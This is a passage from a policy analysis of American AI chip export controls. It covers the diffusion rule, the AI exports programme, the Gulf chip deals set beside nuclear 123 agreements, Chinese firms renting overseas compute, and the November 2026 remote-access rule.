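Tampering is another difficulty. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for sabotage. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one 63 per cent of the time. That would help against an attempt to build a secret cluster, but they note that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy out a powerful model, and the test would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

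None of this could be ready for the sales already under way. Location software might work on some existing chips, but a sealed security processor has to be installed at the factory. Aarne and Petrie warn that large stocks of chips without one would let their owners avoid the rules, so any later agreement would have to require that those chips be registered or retired. The H200s now in China and Hong Kong would be among them.

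## Selling the full AI stack to allies and partners

China could turn down American chips because it had its own chip industry to protect. Most of the other countries that Washington wants to supply have no comparable industry. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Indonesia and Brazil cannot make an advanced AI chip, and none of them has trained a model to rival the best American or Chinese ones. They are more like the countries that bought American reactors in the 1960s, which accepted conditions because they badly wanted the reactors and had few other suppliers. A few partners have more leverage because they could withhold supplies that American companies need. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, South Korea makes most of the memory and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to print chips.

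The typical partner would need a long time to replace the supplier (R in the leverage formula). Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and China wants most of Huawei's output. Washington has also told these buyers to keep Chinese companies from getting or using the chips. In its public case for selling chips to China, it never said what it wanted from the buyers.

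G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, shows that this can work. It used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it began removing the equipment in 2023 and then sold the shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Access to American chips was probably G42's main motive, although the UAE also relies on American arms.

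### The diffusion rule and the exports programme

The Biden administration tried to set terms for every buyer at once. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025 and usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were still barred from buying. Most of the rest, including India, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states, could buy up to a quota.

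Between 2025 and 2027, each middle-tier country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota, and companies that met security standards could earn their own allowances. American cloud companies with a general approval could build abroad, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

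Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American partners. The rule formally remained in place, unenforced, until November 2026, so nobody knows how middle-tier countries would have behaved under it.

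President Trump's Executive Order 14320, signed in July 2025, took the opposite approach and told the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole AI stack. The department opened applications in April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer a package with five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
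2. data pipelines and labelling
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or government administration

An American company must lead each group. The department presumes that hardware qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the entity that owns the model. No package may include a Chinese open-weight model. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country.

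The business software company Salesforce leads one of the groups. Its package combines a cloud platform on American infrastructure, data-management software, its own and other companies' models, and a system for running AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

Designation puts a package on a list that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. It can also bring introductions to governments, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal loans, but it guarantees none of these, nor a sale. The call for proposals sets almost no requirements for the buyer, so any conditions on the buyer's conduct have to come from the export licence or a separate agreement between governments.

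Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that Washington should use the programme as economic statecraft and stop treating it as a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. They have a point about leverage, because a buyer has little reason to do anything in return for government help with a sale that would have happened without it.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that a Commerce official said this was three times what the department had expected. It also reported that officials worried they had too few staff to carry out the work.

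On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. They are led by 19 companies, some of which lead several (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). The department had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, which would have meant deciding on the last applications by about mid-September. Unsuccessful applicants may revise and resubmit. By the November announcement, the administration had officially replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program. On 30 November it opened a second route for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

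The number of applications is better evidence of sellers' interest than of buyers' demand, because applicants did not have to name a customer and an offer can be listed on the menu without a foreign government spending anything.

### Chips for the Gulf

The largest sales have come through direct deals with Gulf governments. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Press reports said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which were in Nvidia's leading range at the time. Qatar followed a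 year later.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | 35,000 approved for Humain in 2025; Humain has plans for up to 600,000 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Operators | G42 builds the first large cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it | Humain, partly for American customers | 100,000 chips for the state company QAI, 200,000 for American operators |
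| Investment promised | $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion | An economic partnership that Washington values at $1.2 trillion or more |
| Progress | First 200 megawatts of buildings complete in December 2026 | 84-megawatt expansion announced in October 2026 | Deal announced in November 2026 |

The investment figures are pledges, and some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway. The UAE also made a more specific promise to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it gets at home. This condition helps the American economy but does not control how the UAE uses its chips.

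Deliveries are harder to establish than approvals. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and held licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The first big cluster on the new campus, Stargate UAE, will draw 1 gigawatt when complete, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that its developers have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, though the chips may not yet be installed. If each B300 and its share of a server draw about 1,890 watts, those buildings could power at most 106,000 chips, and fewer after cooling.

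Saudi Arabia has more left to build. Humain is adding 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer it has not named, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) in The National. The whole expansion could power about 44,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and in September was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. Construction in both countries continued during the American war with Iran.

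Gulf governments host far more computing power than they control, because American companies get most of the capacity in every one of these arrangements with a published split. The American share is two-thirds in Qatar and at least 60 per cent in Humain's expansion, and it was four-fifths in the reported plan for the UAE.

The UAE now has the easiest terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule effective 10 July 2026, lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully applied to keep it by then.

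### The Gulf deals beside a 123 agreement

The UAE has bought nuclear technology and chips under American terms. Its 2009 nuclear agreement is among the strictest the United States has signed, but its chip terms are much looser.

| Term of a 123 agreement | Nearest term in the Gulf chip deals |
|---|---|
| Congress has 90 days in which to block it | None: the Commerce Department can act alone, without public comment |
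| No military use | None: the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces may receive chips without a licence |
| International inspectors check material and sites | None: BIS monitors compliance and keeps an export control officer in the UAE |
| American consent before enrichment or reprocessing | None: an owner may train a model and copy its weights |
| American consent before transfer to others | A licence for transfer to an unapproved user, checks on customers and limits on remote access |
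| Adequate physical security | Similar |
| Right of return after a breach | None, though American operators keep control of their own chips |

The security terms in the right-hand column come mainly from Qatar's deal. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the deal's requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks as similar to those in earlier deals in the region.

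Without international inspection, a breach is harder to prove to governments that distrust Washington. An IAEA finding carries weight with them, but a BIS finding is one party's word against another's. Inspection also becomes subject to American priorities. The IAEA keeps inspecting when those change, but a BIS officer works for an administration that may want an Emirati investment or a Saudi vote more than it wants to find a breach, which lowers p, the chance of a cut-off.

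Removing the licence requirement also reduces the information BIS routinely receives, because exporters applying for a licence have to say who will use the chips and for what. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year from the UAE. It can still withdraw a buyer's approval, but it will know less when deciding whether to do so.

American ownership makes up for some of this. If OpenAI and Oracle run a cluster, Washington can order them to stop serving a local customer that day, without needing a right of return. The demand that G42 become American, unlike any ever made of a reactor customer, goes further because it would put the Emirati company's data centres everywhere under American law.

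The host also gains some leverage, because it controls the land, the electricity and the police. A 5-gigawatt campus could hold 2 million Rubin chips at 2,500 watts each, and American companies that relied on those chips would lobby hard against any quarrel with Abu Dhabi. Critics of the Saudi nuclear agreement worry that the kingdom might seize an American-run enrichment plant, and a government could seize a data centre in the same way.

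### How renting passes capability through a third country

A security agreement with one government does little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. Until November 2026, American rules mostly dealt with who received a chip. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even if they were going to another country. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to that Chinese company.

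The tenant's engineers can work from Beijing, sending their code and data to the Malaysian data centre over the internet, then starting and monitoring the training run from there. With 50,000 B300s at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 129 days. The engineers can then copy the weights home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in less than 15 minutes. If the landlord then ends the lease, the tenant keeps the model and loses only access to the chips it would need to train the next one.

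China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32 per cent by 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of the rented power is in South-East Asia, so that region supplies roughly 15 per cent of China's total. This renting helps explain how Chinese companies could keep training leading models while Beijing let in so few H200s.

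Operators seldom publish their tenants' names, so it is uncertain how much of the region's industry depends on Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero puts the Chinese-linked share of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32 per cent, counting only known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent.

Chips also reach China physically. In November 2026, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), but nobody has confirmed how it got from there to China. One rack is trivial compared with the rental market, but it shows that a licence alone did not keep the chips where the exporter had sent them.

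### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close both routes. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise it.

Its first part covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. One that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future supplies.

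"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, counted across any sites that work together as one. About 760 H200s reach that level. They would draw less than a megawatt and take some 52 years to finish the training run described above, so the threshold covers nearly every commercial AI data centre with sizeable Chinese customers. A Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit from many unconnected providers, but it could not easily combine that capacity for one large run.

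The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the tenants. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS says these five countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with penalties that could include import restrictions and a lower standing in American export rules. The same document finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

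The data-centre rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. This exemption looks hard to police. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs large numbers of chips for its recommender systems and could switch them overnight to training a language model.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Buyers may reasonably wonder which part of the American government will write the next rule. Garcia Herrero also notes that a trade truce between the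 United States and China ends on 10 January, more than a month before existing data centres need their licences, so negotiators could still bargain the rule away.

Governments in the region responded cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their Singapore links to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told data-centre operators to comply with the US rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

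Malaysia's answer came two days after the rule became public. It is fairly good evidence of leverage, because a government with a lot to lose accepted an American limit on whom companies in its territory could serve. But a public instruction is easy to issue, and operators with Chinese owners and tenants have strong reasons to look for a way around it.

### How buyers hedge

Many partner governments are trying to become less dependent, usually under the name of sovereign AI. The term can mean local data centres, local models or both, but seldom local chips. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi company presented its deployment as a boost to sovereign AI. Such a project protects its owner if a cloud company ends a contract, but it does not shorten R for the next generation of chips.

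Hedging has gone furthest with models, because Chinese developers release good ones for free. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. That November, Singapore's national AI programme switched the base of its South-East Asian language model from Meta's Llama to Qwen. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. Washington regards the UAE, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as partners, and G42 had earlier removed its Huawei equipment to please the Americans.

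Some governments do not want to depend on China either. K2 Think's developers built its 2026 successor on their own base model. In January 2026, South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national model competition after finding that Naver had used part of a Qwen model. South Korea can be strict because it has several capable developers.

Buyers have made much less progress with chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors. The government disowned the announcement within about a day, after it drew attention in Washington. The Commerce Department had just warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. Humain's chief executive has said the company will not buy from Huawei. South Korean companies are designing chips for running models, and the electronics group LG has adopted one from a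 local start-up. But the country still agreed in October 2025 to take 260,000 Nvidia chips.

Buying chips from several American companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, is another common precaution. It makes a customer less vulnerable to a shortage or price rise at any one company, but not to an export ban, because BIS controls exports by all three.

### Strict terms and loose terms

In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the diffusion rule would push middle-tier countries towards China, because they could no longer count on getting enough American chips. The history of nuclear fuel gives his argument some support, because customers who doubted American promises of fuel in the 1970s funded other suppliers.

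Those who favour strict terms reply that a seller has to ask for concessions to get them. G42 dropped Huawei while American chips were scarce and licences uncertain. Now that G42 can import without a licence, Washington has less to offer in return for further concessions, though that permission comes up for renewal in April 2027. The permission for the Emirati armed forces has no expiry date.

Each argument is right about a different layer of the stack. A government that dislikes American terms for a model can easily download Qwen instead, so strict terms on models mostly send it to a Chinese developer. It has no such ready alternative for chips while Huawei struggles to supply even China. If Epoch AI is right that a lack of memory will hold Huawei back until about 2028, the United States has perhaps two years in which strict terms on chips will lose it few customers, after which Smith's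 warning becomes more serious.

The purpose of the terms also affects how buyers respond to them. The diffusion rule capped a country's imports regardless of its behaviour, which gave it a reason to resent the United States and only a limited reward for co-operating. A data centre can obey a ban on serving Chinese companies, but the November rule also requires licences from Malaysian and Singaporean companies with no Chinese customers, while exempting their American competitors. In the early 1970s European governments suspected that American security conditions on enrichment protected American sales, and buyers in South-East Asia now have similar grounds for suspicion.

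Frequent rule changes may do more harm than strict rules. In 22 months, the rules for Malaysia went from a proposed quota to no quota, and then to a licence requirement for every shipment to a non-American company. Investors built data centres while there was no quota, and some of them now have 90 days to get permission for tenants they took on lawfully. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave existing reactor customers two years to meet its new terms.

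The first licensing decisions under the November rule will show Malaysian and Singaporean companies whether complying gets them chips sooner. If BIS quickly approves chips for a data centre that has given up its Chinese tenants, others will have a reason to do the same. If that data centre waits as long as one that kept its Chinese tenants, it will have lost the rent for no benefit, and companies will be more willing to consider buying from Huawei.
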